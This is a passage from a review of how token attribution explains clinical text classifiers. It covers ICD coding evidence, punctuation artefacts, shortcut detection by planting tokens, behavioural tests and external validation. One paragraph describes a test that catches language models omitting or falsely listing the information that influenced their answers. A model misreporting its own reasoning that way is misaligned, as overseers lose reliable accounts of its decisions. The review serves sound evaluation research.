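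The second column of results is the most informative about the model's reasoning. Training on marked evidence raised F1 by 5.6 points for attention but by only 0.3 for integrated gradients. If the model had learned to rely on the same words as coders, both scores should have improved noticeably. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mostly corrects a weakness of attention as an explanation and does little to change how the model decides. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that coding accuracy did not change. However, gradient scores are noisy and could have missed a real change in the model's reasoning.

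Plausibility also did not reliably predict the results of deletion tests. In the models trained on marked evidence, attention agreed with the coders much more than integrated gradients did. Attention had better comprehensiveness (0.84 compared with 0.74) but worse sufficiency (0.42 compared with 0.28, where lower is better).

### Context stored in punctuation

The attention explanations often gave high scores to tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets, asterisks and line breaks. These tokens make up 32.2% of all tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those inside evidence spans. Across the ten models with ordinary training, attention's F1 was lower when more of its five highest-scoring tokens were such symbols (correlation −0.89).

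Edin and colleagues suggest a possible cause. The encoder, meaning the layers below the final attention layer, mixes information between positions, so the vector at a bracket's position may contain information about the diagnosis next to it. If the final layer uses that vector, a high attention weight on the bracket correctly shows where the layer gets its information, but the reader sees only a highlighted bracket. Hiding the bracket in the input may barely change the prediction, because the diagnosis is still there and the encoder can store the same information at another position.

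The hypothesis would also explain why the explanations depend so much on the seed. The training objective rewards correct codes regardless of where the encoder stores the context, so models trained with different seeds can store it in different positions. With ordinary training, the standard deviation of the F1 over ten seeds was 5.3 for attention and 1.2 for input times gradient, but only 0.3 for coding accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had found the same problem with CAML. Its attention had an average F1 of 21.4 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.0, because one seed did far better than the others. A team that trained CAML only once could have reported good or poor explanations, depending on the seed.

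Even ten seeds may be too few. In a second test, on 242 summaries, attention from the models with gradient regularisation did better than in the first, and its standard deviation fell from 5.9 to 1.1. Edin and colleagues attribute the difference to luck, because none of the ten new models was especially bad.

As a partial check, they set all the symbols' scores to zero. This raised attention's F1 by 3.7 points to 40.2 and AttInGrad's to 42.4. Ignoring punctuation therefore accounts for much of AttInGrad's advantage, but not all of it. The check doesn't show that the encoder stores context in the symbols. Showing that would take an experiment that alters the vectors inside the network.

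### Filtering words before an expert judges them

Setting those scores to zero made the explanation look more like a coder's but did not change the model. Researchers who filter the words before showing them to an expert can produce the same effect without measuring it. Miok and colleagues removed function words from LIME's list, and a heart failure study went further.

In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted which heart-failure patients in intensive care would die in hospital, using admission notes and measurements such as urine output. They scored the tokens of the notes with integrated gradients, then removed all numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters, and set aside common words like "in", "to" and "with". After a clinical expert assessed the tokens, they interpreted the top 20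 "clinically meaningful" ones, which include "failure", "pain", "pneumonia", "fall" and "shock". They conclude that the ranking has "face validity".

Because the published top 20 includes only clinically meaningful words, it could have looked the same even if 40 of the model's 60 highest-scoring tokens had been punctuation and fragments. The rule about short tokens also removes abbreviations like "MI" for a heart attack, and it removes "no", the most common sign of negation, even though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that negation can change the meaning of a word such as "fall". The expert's interpretations are flexible too. They read "failure", the top-ranked word, as a sign of severe illness, but every patient in the study has heart failure. In some notes the word may refer to failing kidneys or lungs, which the token alone can't show.

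The model may still be good. Adding the notes to the measurements improved its predictions on held-out patients, raising AUROC from 0.790 to 0.838. But the list would be better evidence if it gave each token's original rank and how many higher-ranked tokens the researchers had removed.

A ratio can produce the same impression as a filtered list. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *X-FEMR*, wanted to explain a large model trained on coded health records, not on text. They trained a second, smaller transformer, called a surrogate, to imitate its predictions and applied SHAP to the surrogate. They then measured clinical alignment as

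$$R=\frac{\sum_{f\in F_c}c(f)}{\sum_{f\in F}c(f)}$$

where $F$ is the set of tokens from the SHAP analysis, $F_c$ is the subset that earlier medical studies support as predictors, and $c(f)$ counts how often token $f$ occurs. The ratio was 0.3093 for long hospital stays (2,257 of 7,296 events) and 0.2717 for transfers to intensive care. Huang and colleagues describe this as good alignment with clinical knowledge.

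The study gives no ratio for randomly chosen tokens, so it's hard to tell whether 0.31 is high. Most of the recognised events were heart rates, blood pressures, temperatures and breathing rates. Nurses record these many times a day, so a random sample of the records might also contain many of them. For long stays, the list of recognised predictors includes patients' diagnoses in general, which makes a match even easier.

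Huang and colleagues also acknowledge a mismatch between the surrogate and the original model, and the surrogate detected only a quarter of the positive cases for intensive-care transfers. Even a perfect ratio would describe only the surrogate, which could reach predictions similar to the original model's from different events.

### Language models that quote their evidence

Newer coding systems often use a large language model that quotes the passage supporting each code. These quotes match human marks much better than attention does. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals marked the supporting passages in 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV. They marked about 36 spans per summary, compared with 14 for MDACE's coders, and their spans were more than twice as long. Google's Gemini 2 Flash reached a token F1 of 30.1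 against these marks, while PLM-ICD's attention reached 4.3.

The set-up explains part of the gap. The marks cover roughly 13 tokens per code, while Li and colleagues selected the 200 tokens with the most attention. If they selected 200 for each code, even a perfect ranking would have an F1 of only about 12. A large gap remains with 50 tokens on the most common codes, where PLM-ICD reached an F1 of 8.1 and Gemini 29.4.

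The two systems also had different tasks. Li and colleagues gave Gemini a code and asked it to find supporting text, so its quotes explain why the code fits the patient but contain no information about why PLM-ICD assigned it. PLM-ICD's 200 tokens did badly with human readers but were fairly faithful. On the 50 most common codes, the classifier lost only about 10% of its precision when given those tokens alone.

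Plausibility was easy to increase without changing the classifier. When Li and colleagues showed Gemini five examples of how the annotators had marked evidence for high blood pressure, its token F1 for that code rose from 27.0 to 53.8. They also trained a new model on Gemini's quotes to mark evidence and assign codes together. This model scored an F1 of 26.5 for matching whole evidence spans, compared with 4.1 for PLM-ICD. However, its coding F1, averaged so that rare codes count as much as common ones, was 53.5, compared with 61.1 for PLM-ICD.

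A more promising approach makes the quote part of the decision. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to write each evidence span first, then the code and its official description. They trained it on 200,000 short spans and only 248 complete documents. On MDACE it reached a coding F1 of 57.2, compared with 54.8 for PLM-ICD. It also beat three systems built on GPT-5, including the multi-agent design from *Code Like Humans* (2025), which reached 46.0.

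Zhang and colleagues also trained the same language model on about 120,000 documents in two ways. It scored 47.0 when trained on codes alone and 55.7 when trained on codes plus evidence written by a larger model. Learning to write the evidence evidently helps the model assign codes, so the quotes are linked more closely to its decisions than highlighting added afterwards could be.

This still doesn't prove that a particular quote determined a particular code. The model has both the quote and the whole note as input when it writes the code, so it could quote a laboratory result but take the code from a list of diagnoses at the end of the note. A researcher could test this by replacing the quote with one about another disease and checking whether the code changes. Measuring the quotes' overlap with human marks isn't enough, because a model that ignored its own quotes could get the same overlap.

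### Should the explanation of a mistake look sensible?

Suppose a classifier wrongly suggests the code for pneumonia because the note contains the phrase "aspiration precautions", a routine measure for patients who have trouble swallowing. A faithful explanation would highlight that phrase, and the coder would see that it doesn't justify the code. A method designed to please coders might instead highlight "possible pneumonia" in the doctor's early list of possible diagnoses, which would look more convincing and make the mistake harder to catch.

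Edin and colleagues therefore want researchers to put faithfulness first, and to work separately on making models use the evidence that people use. An explanation of a wrong prediction can be both plausible and faithful, though they write that it can look plausible only by ignoring the model's actual reasoning. For example, the toy classifier that subtracts a fixed amount for "no" could wrongly assign pneumonia to a note that rules it out, and "pneumonia" would be both the most plausible highlight and a faithful one. But a method whose explanations look equally convincing for right and wrong predictions should arouse suspicion.

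Their results include a partial test, which compares codes that the models with ordinary training predicted correctly with codes that the coders had assigned but the models missed.

| Explanation | F1 for correctly predicted codes | F1 for missed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 39.6 | 27.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 33.7 | 27.8 |
| AttInGrad | 43.9 | 35.7 |

The overlap is lower for missed codes with every method, as expected if the models missed some of them by overlooking the evidence. Missed codes may also be rarer and have evidence that is harder for any method to find. The remaining overlap isn't necessarily a fault, since a model can respond to the right words but too weakly to assign the code.

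This comparison leaves out the model's wrong suggestions, which are the mistakes a coder would see. MDACE contains marked evidence only for codes the coders assigned, so nobody can calculate the overlap for a wrong suggestion. Beckh and colleagues point out that published scores include codes the model missed, though only its suggestions, right or wrong, matter in practice. For one model they examined, 212 of the 586 test cases were missed codes. They ask researchers to report at least how many wrong suggestions the evaluation excludes.

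### Highlights as a way to find the passage

The best argument for plausible highlights is that they help a coder check whether the note supports the code, which often doesn't require knowing how the model decided. The coder can check by reading the highlighted passage. For this purpose, it makes little difference whether the classifier used the passage or a separate search found it.

Beckh and colleagues took this view when they re-examined the models of Edin and colleagues. They counted highlights within ten tokens of the marked evidence as close, because pointing the coder to the right part of the text is often enough. In about 80% of cases, the better of their two models highlighted at least one marked token. When there was no overlap, about half of the highlights still had the same meaning as the marked evidence, usually because the note mentioned the condition more than once. The 80%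 is probably a little high, since they picked the models with the best explanation scores and a hospital would more likely pick the most accurate one.

Some highlights marked related facts instead of the diagnosis. The models highlighted "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, along with "shingles", and for the depression code they highlighted "anxiety" along with "depression". A drug prescribed because of the diagnosis isn't independent evidence for it. But a coder who sees "acyclovir" highlighted can look for the diagnosis nearby, so the highlight may save time even though it's a poor justification.

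Checking the highlighted passage can miss errors. A highlight that supports a code doesn't lead the coder to a later line that rules the disease out, and a coder in a hurry may accept a convincing phrase without reading the text around it. Checking also works only when the note can confirm the prediction. A coder can confirm from the text that a patient has shingles. But if a model predicts a high risk of death and highlights "shock", a doctor can confirm from the admission note that the patient is in shock, not that the patient will die.

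## Can token scores reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut?

Attribution scores are probably most useful when developers check a classifier for faults, before any coder or doctor uses it. A common fault is relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. If one ward prints its own header on discharge summaries and its patients tend to stay longer, a classifier can learn to predict long stays from the header. Ordinary testing won't expose this, because the held-out notes come from the same hospital and have the same header.

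Debugging is also less demanding than the other uses of attribution. The header only has to rank high enough for a developer to notice it, and the exact size of its score hardly matters. A word that looks out of place is useful here, although it would count against the explanation in a test of plausibility. Developers can also follow up by editing notes and rerunning the model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites medical imaging studies in which heatmaps exposed models that relied on doctors' marks and tags in the pictures.

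### Shortcuts documented in clinical text

Classifiers that detect depression from interviews provide a clear example of a shortcut. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained some classifiers only on the participants' words and others only on the interviewers' words. On a set of Italian interviews, the language model Longformer reached an average F1 of 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants' words. An earlier paper, *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), reported the same kind of bias in a widely used set of American interviews. The effect is less consistent on held-out test data from two English-language sets, where Longformer did better with the interviewers' words on one (0.56 against 0.40) and worse on the other (0.53 against 0.68).

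Word scores helped locate this shortcut. A second model, which gives each word a probability of indicating depression, concentrated on a few questions in the English interviews, such as "Do you still go to therapy?" Interviewers probably ask this mostly of people who have already mentioned treatment, so the question itself is a clue that the person has depression.

The hospital that produced a note can be a shortcut too. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) combined the social-history sections of notes from two sources. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the University of Washington sections and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III sections, a difference probably due to how the two sets were sampled. In such a mixture, any heading or abbreviation typical of the Washington notes predicts drug abuse.

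Templates and formatting can have a similar effect within one hospital. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days of discharge. Blocking its internal features for formatting and de-identification marks improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

De-identification marks replace names and other private details in research data. According to *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), MIMIC-III uses tags that show the type of detail removed, such as a first name, while MIMIC-IV uses three underscores for everything. The paper notes that the tags can be informative. For example, a note with many removed names might describe a patient who saw many specialists. The underscores that LIME ranked highly in the kidney-stone summaries may be de-identification marks. A working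 hospital's notes contain real names instead, so a model that relied on the marks would not have them there.

Other phrases record a decision that doctors have already taken. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, argue that words about comfort care, treatment limits or family meetings are a consequence of such a decision and don't predict death in any useful sense. Their article is a perspective piece and not an experiment, but others describe the same problem:

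- *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of antibiotics started for sepsis, which reveal that the team already suspected it.
- *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, which covers coded records, points out that hospitals finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, so a model that predicts death in hospital may receive the code for brain death as an input.
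- *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT* warns that its discharge summaries may give away the diagnosis, although a manual keyword search found no explicit mention of it.

Whether a phrase like "palliative care" is a shortcut depends on when the hospital uses the model. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* counts palliative care as a clinically plausible sign of risk, which is reasonable for a prediction made at discharge, when the team knows about the referral. For a prediction on the day of admission, the phrase would reveal a referral that had not happened yet.

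Wording also differs between groups of patients. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to predict whether the patient was Black or white. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. Some of the predictive words named diseases that are more common in one group, such as sickle cell anaemia. Others, such as "reddened" and "bruising", predicted that a patient was white, perhaps because nurses more often miss these signs on darker skin. If doctors treat the two groups differently, a model trained on their decisions can learn the difference from this wording.

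### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In real notes nobody has a full list of the shortcuts a model has learned, so it's hard to tell how many an attribution method misses. Bastings and colleagues avoided this by planting shortcuts of their own in general text:

1. Choose a rule, for example that a special token always means a positive review.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the token at a random place, and set each label according to the rule.
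3. Train one model on the original data plus these copies, and another on the original data alone.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the planted token.
5. Apply each attribution method to the model trained with the copies.
6. Check whether the planted token comes first in the ranking.

The fourth step establishes the correct answer, which is that the models trained with the planted rule used the planted token. They were right on at least 99.7% of the new texts, while the models trained without the rule were right on 50%, which is chance. Both groups performed almost equally well on ordinary texts, so a standard test would not have revealed the shortcut.

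Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on short film-review sentences (SST2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They also planted two harder rules. In one, a token determined the label only if a second token was present. In the other, the order of two tokens determined the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on combinations of tokens, since "3" alone doesn't mean that a review is negative but "3 out of 10" does.

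The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on the full-length reviews. The top is first place for the single-token rule and the first two places for the other rules.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| IG, logits, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
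| IG, probabilities, mask baseline | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| IG, logits, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| IG, logits, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| IG, probabilities, padding baseline | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

Integrated gradients ranked the planted token first in 99% of the reviews with one pair of settings but in only 21% with another, even though the token completely determined the label. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. A method that does well on one model may also do poorly on another. The simplest method, which measures the length of the gradient at each token, did best on BERT but was much worse on the LSTM for rules with two tokens, where it usually scored about 0.5. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader going down its LSTM ranking had to check 26 tokens on average to find both tokens of the token-in-context rule.

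These results are from 2021 and are weak evidence about which method would work best on a current model. The experiment also left out SHAP and used only one training run for each setting. Its planted tokens were symbols that appeared nowhere in the original data, which probably made them easier to find than an ordinary clinical phrase.

Planted cues have also been used to test newer language models. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a question and a piece of text pointing to one answer. The model answers and then lists the information it relied on. The test records an omission if the model leaves out text that influenced its answer, and a false attribution if it lists text that had no influence. This checks the model's own account rather than token scores, but both errors would matter just as much in a clinical note highlighted by token score.

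### Known and unknown shortcuts

Unlike researchers who plant a shortcut, a developer usually doesn't know which token to look for, and may look only at notes that don't contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

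They then measured how similar the models' heatmaps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's integrated gradients map had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so the method finds a visible cue fairly well when it is present. For X-rays without the tag, the faulty and normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.35. The maps differed, but a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and these X-rays have no tag to highlight. None of the attribution methods revealed the blurred background well, even when the researchers knew about it.

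The maps also produced false alarms, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model uses it. On tagged X-rays, the normal model's map had a similarity of 0.46 to the ideal map for the faulty model, although the normal model didn't rely on the tag. For dog photographs, the similarity was 0.77.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 4 with no explanation and 3 with maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient method. With a warning, the rating with SmoothGrad was still 3. The maps may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against drawing too broad a conclusion and proposes another measure,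 by which some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, used both images and text. For the images, they assigned random labels to photographs of birds and altered those in one class, for example with a watermark, so that only the alteration predicted the label. SHAP did best of the five methods, but when the altered area covered 40% of the picture, SHAP gave that area only 69% of the total attribution on average, although nearly all of it should have gone there. The methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If that holds for clinical notes, a classifier that relies on a missing section would be especially hard to catch.

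For the text experiment, they gave beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. An LSTM with attention then predicted the labels with over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. This result for attention can't be carried over to SHAP or integrated gradients. But even a method that ranked "the" first might not have helped in the kidney-stone and heart-failure studies, because the researchers filtered out common words before interpreting their lists.

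Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before they analyse the real model. A hospital could plant a phrase in a copy of its training notes, train a model on them, and check whether its attribution method finds the phrase. This takes less work than collecting expert marks, and it tests the exact settings the hospital plans to use. If the method misses the planted phrase, the hospital has little reason to trust it to find an unknown one.

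### When there is no word to highlight

Some shortcuts don't depend on any particular word. Suppose a classifier's output is

$$f=0.10+0.50L+0.20s$$

where $L$ is 1 if the note has more than 1,000 tokens and $s$ is 1 if it contains "sepsis". For a 1,200-token note that contains the word, the output is 0.80, and most of that comes from the length. If the baseline is a row of 1,200 mask tokens, its output is already 0.60, because it is just as long. Only 0.20 remains to be divided, and "sepsis" gets all of it. If SHAP instead deleted tokens outright, the effect of length would enter the scores, but 1,200 tokens would share it equally and get about 0.0004 each. Either way, "sepsis" is the only word that stands out.

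A classifier may also use the order of sections as a shortcut. Masking a heading hides its words but leaves the sections in place, so the scores may not reflect the effect of their order. Partly for this reason, Bastings and colleagues restricted their study to shortcuts made of words. They doubt that a person could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

Style can be spread over so many words that none of them looks important. Adam and colleagues removed from one hospital's notes the 25 words that best predicted each race, and the model's AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. They also showed ten notes to each of 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They conclude that experts couldn't recognise this kind of bias even from perfect highlights, because they wouldn't know that the highlighted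 words were related to race.

A simulation by the same researchers shows that such a spread-out cue can affect care. They paired real notes with invented treatment decisions in which eligible Black patients received a treatment 30 percentage points less often than eligible white patients. A model trained on notes without explicit mentions of race then recommended the treatment to Black patients nearly 10 percentage points less often than to white patients. Comparing the recommendations for the two groups revealed the gap without token scores.

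### Following up a suspicious word

A suspicious word near the top of a ranking is a good reason to investigate, but the classifier may rely on a shortcut even when no such word appears there. The developers may have used an attribution setting that misses the cue or looked only at notes that don't contain it, or the model may rely on the length or style of the note. Highlighting more notes of the same kind would not rule out these possibilities.

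A suspicious word can be a shortcut only if it predicts the label in the training data, so that is the first thing to check. Even if it does, the model may not use it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the models' training data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether a model relies on such a cue, they looked at examples where the cue is present but the label is the opposite of what it suggests. A model that relies on the cue should get these wrong unusually often.

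The next step is to edit the cue out of the text without changing the meaning. In *UNMASK*, a language model rewrites the text, a program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the meaning is the same. The cue counts as a shortcut only if the predicted probability of the associated label falls by a statistically significant amount. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, while RoBERTa relied on six, so two models trained on the same data can learn different shortcuts. For film reviews, none of the suspected cues met this criterion.

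An edit can also add the cue. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found that the phrase "chest examination" in chest X-ray reports was associated with the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every report raised the classifier's accuracy on "no finding" reports by 2.1% and lowered its accuracy on abnormal reports by 2.2%. These average effects are small, but the classifier also labelled a sentence that explicitly mentioned signs of disease as "no finding". Developers should therefore look at individual errors as well as the average.

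Once an edit has confirmed the shortcut, the developers can remove the cue from the training notes and retrain. They should keep everything else the same, so that any change in performance comes from the removal. *Note2Narr*, for example, audited narratives that software had written from school counsellors' notes and found diagnostic phrases such as "diagnosed with" in the records of 47 of 224 students. It then masked such cues while keeping the data split, model type and settings fixed.

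Deleting the cue from the text doesn't always improve the classifier. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, removing formatting and similar artefacts from the notes raised AUROC in one of four comparisons and lowered it in the other three. The paper's method, which subtracts the corresponding features inside the network during training, raised AUROC in five of eight comparisons. But a language model chose which features to remove, and no clinician checked the choices. All the notes came from one institution, where a working shortcut helps prediction, so removing one could lower AUROC even if it made the model better.

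A fairer test uses notes in which the cue and the label come apart. Ding and colleagues created such tests by resampling their two sources. In training, 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes mentioned drug abuse. They then varied the ratio between these rates in the test notes, in some cases until drug abuse was more common in the MIMIC notes. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that also received the source $z$ during training and averaged over the possible sources when making a prediction:

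$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $y$ is the label. Because $z$ can account for the difference between the sources, the model is less likely to learn that difference from headings and local wording. When the input recorded only which words appeared in the text, the ordinary model's area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) varied between 0.87 and 0.95 as the test notes changed, while the adjusted model's stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. The adjusted model scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the ordinary model when drug abuse became even more concentrated in the Washington notes, as expected if the ordinary model was benefiting from the shortcut.

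Phrases that record a decision are harder to test this way. Few patients who move to comfort care survive, so there may not be enough notes where the phrase appears but the patient survives. Martin-Loeches and Cai suggest checking that every note was written before the prediction, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay and again without the last 48. For patients who die, those hours also contain real signs of deterioration, so a drop in accuracy after the cut reflects the loss of both the shortcut and useful evidence.

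## Is a sensible explanation evidence that the classifier is robust?

When a classifier's top-scoring words make medical sense and nobody has found a shortcut among them, a hospital may take this as a sign that the classifier will work on its own patients. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The highlighted words are relevant to the patient's condition.
2. The model therefore relies on relevant evidence.
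3. This evidence has the same relation to the outcome in other hospitals.
4. The model will therefore work there too.

Relevant highlights don't guarantee that the model relies on relevant evidence. It may also use something the scores miss, such as the length of the note, or it may use the right word in the wrong way. The two toy models for "no pneumonia" had identical scores, but only one handled negation. An explanation of a model also contains no information about other hospitals, so it can't show whether the evidence relates to the outcome in the same way there. Even if the relation holds, the model can fail if the new notes use words it never learned.

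More generally, attribution scores describe one model's output on notes that somebody has already given it, while robustness concerns notes it hasn't received yet.

### "Palliative" at two hospitals

An invented example shows how a sensible score can accompany a useless prediction. Hospital A has 1,000 notes. "Palliative" appears in 100 of them, and 60 of those patients die. Of the other 900 patients, 45 die. A bag-of-words model, which records whether each word occurs and ignores the order, learns to predict the risk of death as

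$$f=0.05+0.55p$$

where $p$ is 1 if the note contains "palliative". Hospital B uses a form that prints "palliative care not indicated" in every note, and 5 of its 100 patients die.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with "palliative" | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Deaths among those patients | 60 | 5 |
| Predicted risk for those patients | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score for "palliative", blank baseline | +0.55 | +0.55 |

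The model predicts 60 deaths at hospital B, 12 times the actual number. It also gives every patient there the same risk, so its AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.50. The score for "palliative" is still plausible, because doctors often refer dying patients to palliative care. The score is also faithful, because deleting the word lowers the model's output from 0.60 to 0.05 at either hospital.

A doctor at hospital B who saw "palliative" highlighted in a note would probably notice "not indicated" beside it. But someone who saw only a list of the model's most important words would have no reason to worry. Using hospital B's average note as the baseline could reveal the problem, because "palliative" would then score zero.

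A model that handles negation might avoid this mistake, but it wouldn't avoid every mistake of this kind. Suppose palliative specialists at a third hospital see every new cancer patient, and only 15 of 100 patients with "palliative" in their notes die. A model could correctly identify from the notes which patients saw a specialist and still predict far too many deaths, because seeing one is less predictive of death at that hospital.

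### Changing one detail about the patient

Developers can look for some of these problems within their own hospital through behavioural testing, which means writing or editing inputs to check a specific behaviour, as software engineers do when they test a program. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to language models in *Beyond Accuracy* because accuracy on held-out texts often overestimates how well a model works. In one of their experiments, people who used their method found almost three times as many bugs as people who didn't.

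Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, applied the idea to 9,829 hospital admission notes from MIMIC-III. They changed only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity and compared the predictions of three BERT-type models. The models had been pretrained on different medical texts and then fine-tuned on the same notes.

| Model | AUROC for death | Mean risk, female | Mean risk, male | Mean risk, transgender |
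|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 0.843 | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.326 |
| CORe | 0.840 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.229 |
| BioBERT | 0.826 | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.117 |

The models rank patients about equally well, but PubMedBERT predicts an average risk nearly three times BioBERT's for the same patients. All three models predict a lower risk when the note describes the patient as transgender. The training data contained only seven such patients, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the models learned from their relatively young age. The effect is small on average across thousands of notes, but it may be larger in individual ones.

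CORe's predicted risk of death by age closely followed the training data, while BioBERT's hardly changed until the patient was over 90. The models also predicted a higher risk of irregular heart rhythms for 73-year-olds than for 74-year-olds, apparently because they treat "73" and "74" as separate words with no order between them.

An explanation that highlighted "73" would look sensible because age affects the heart, but it would not show that the prediction drops for a patient one year older. A developer could find that out by changing one digit and running the model again.

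Behavioural tests are also limited because somebody has to decide what the right response is. Nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient at a different age, so van Aken and colleagues measured how predictions changed, not whether they were correct.

### Changing the wording

Other tests change the wording of the note but not the patient it describes. *RetiJev* (2026) describes small models that answer questions about eye patients, such as the grade of their diabetic eye disease. One version learned only from notes in a standard wording, and another also learned from one paraphrase of each note. The table gives their accuracy on new cases, and that of a larger model not trained on this task.

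| Wording of the test notes | Trained on standard wording | Trained on paraphrases too | Larger comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 99.9% | 87.2% |
| Paraphrased | 83.0% | 99.5% | 84.7% |
| Paraphrased by a different language model | 78.1% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

The version trained on standard wording beats the larger model by 12 points on standard notes but does worse than it on paraphrased notes. A hospital that tested only on standard wording would have picked the less robust model. Training on paraphrases fixed most of the problem. However, language models wrote all of these notes, and doctors may vary their wording in other ways.

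Most recent studies of wording test general language models, which write an answer instead of assigning a label they were trained on. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues gave four such models patient messages and asked whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or referral. The researchers then altered each message in nine ways, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces or more dramatic language. They subtracted the variation that occurs because these models can answer differently when asked the same question twice.

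The advice about managing at home changed about 7 percentage points more often than it did when the same question was asked again. Extra spaces alone raised the rate by 6.4 points, and dramatic language raised it by 12.9. However, a language model wrote the dramatic versions and may sometimes have changed the medical content as well as the tone.

In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection by asking physicians to judge the altered messages too. They kept only the cases where the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same after the change. On those cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and two other models' fell by 13.0 and 14.2. The selection favours the physicians, because it removes the cases where their majority opinion changed, but it doesn't explain why the models differ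 so much from one another. MedGemma, a medical model, was the least accurate on the original messages but lost only 1.3 points.

Changes in presentation affect human readers too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students were given the same three decisions to make as the language models. The models were more sensitive to gender and style, but the students changed their decisions more than the models did when they received a summary written by a language model. Some of those changes may have been justified, because a summary can omit or understate medical details.

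Newer models seem to do better. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ethical decisions about patients. The models' choices changed sharply only when an edit reversed what was at stake, such as which treatment the patient preferred, and not when it rephrased the same preference. This is a narrower test, because the rest of each case stayed word for word the same. Still, the problem is probably smaller in the best current models than the results for GPT-4o and its contemporaries suggest. The small classifiers that hospitals train on their own notes are more like the eye-disease model.

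### Notes from other hospitals

The most direct test of robustness is external validation, because nobody can predict every difference between hospitals. It involves running the model on another hospital's notes and comparing its predictions with the correct labels.

In one of the largest examples, *Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text*, Pandian, Vandervest and colleagues (2025) trained models to assign billing codes for anaesthesia from short descriptions of operations. They trained a separate model for each of 44 US institutions and tested it on the others. The models were 92.5% accurate on average at their own institutions and 22.4 points less accurate elsewhere. One institution writes "Total Knee Replacement" where another's entry includes "R TKA", but correcting the spelling and expanding the abbreviations, partly by hand, raised accuracy at other institutions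 by only half a point. Training on 43 institutions and testing on the remaining one raised it much more, to 84.6%.

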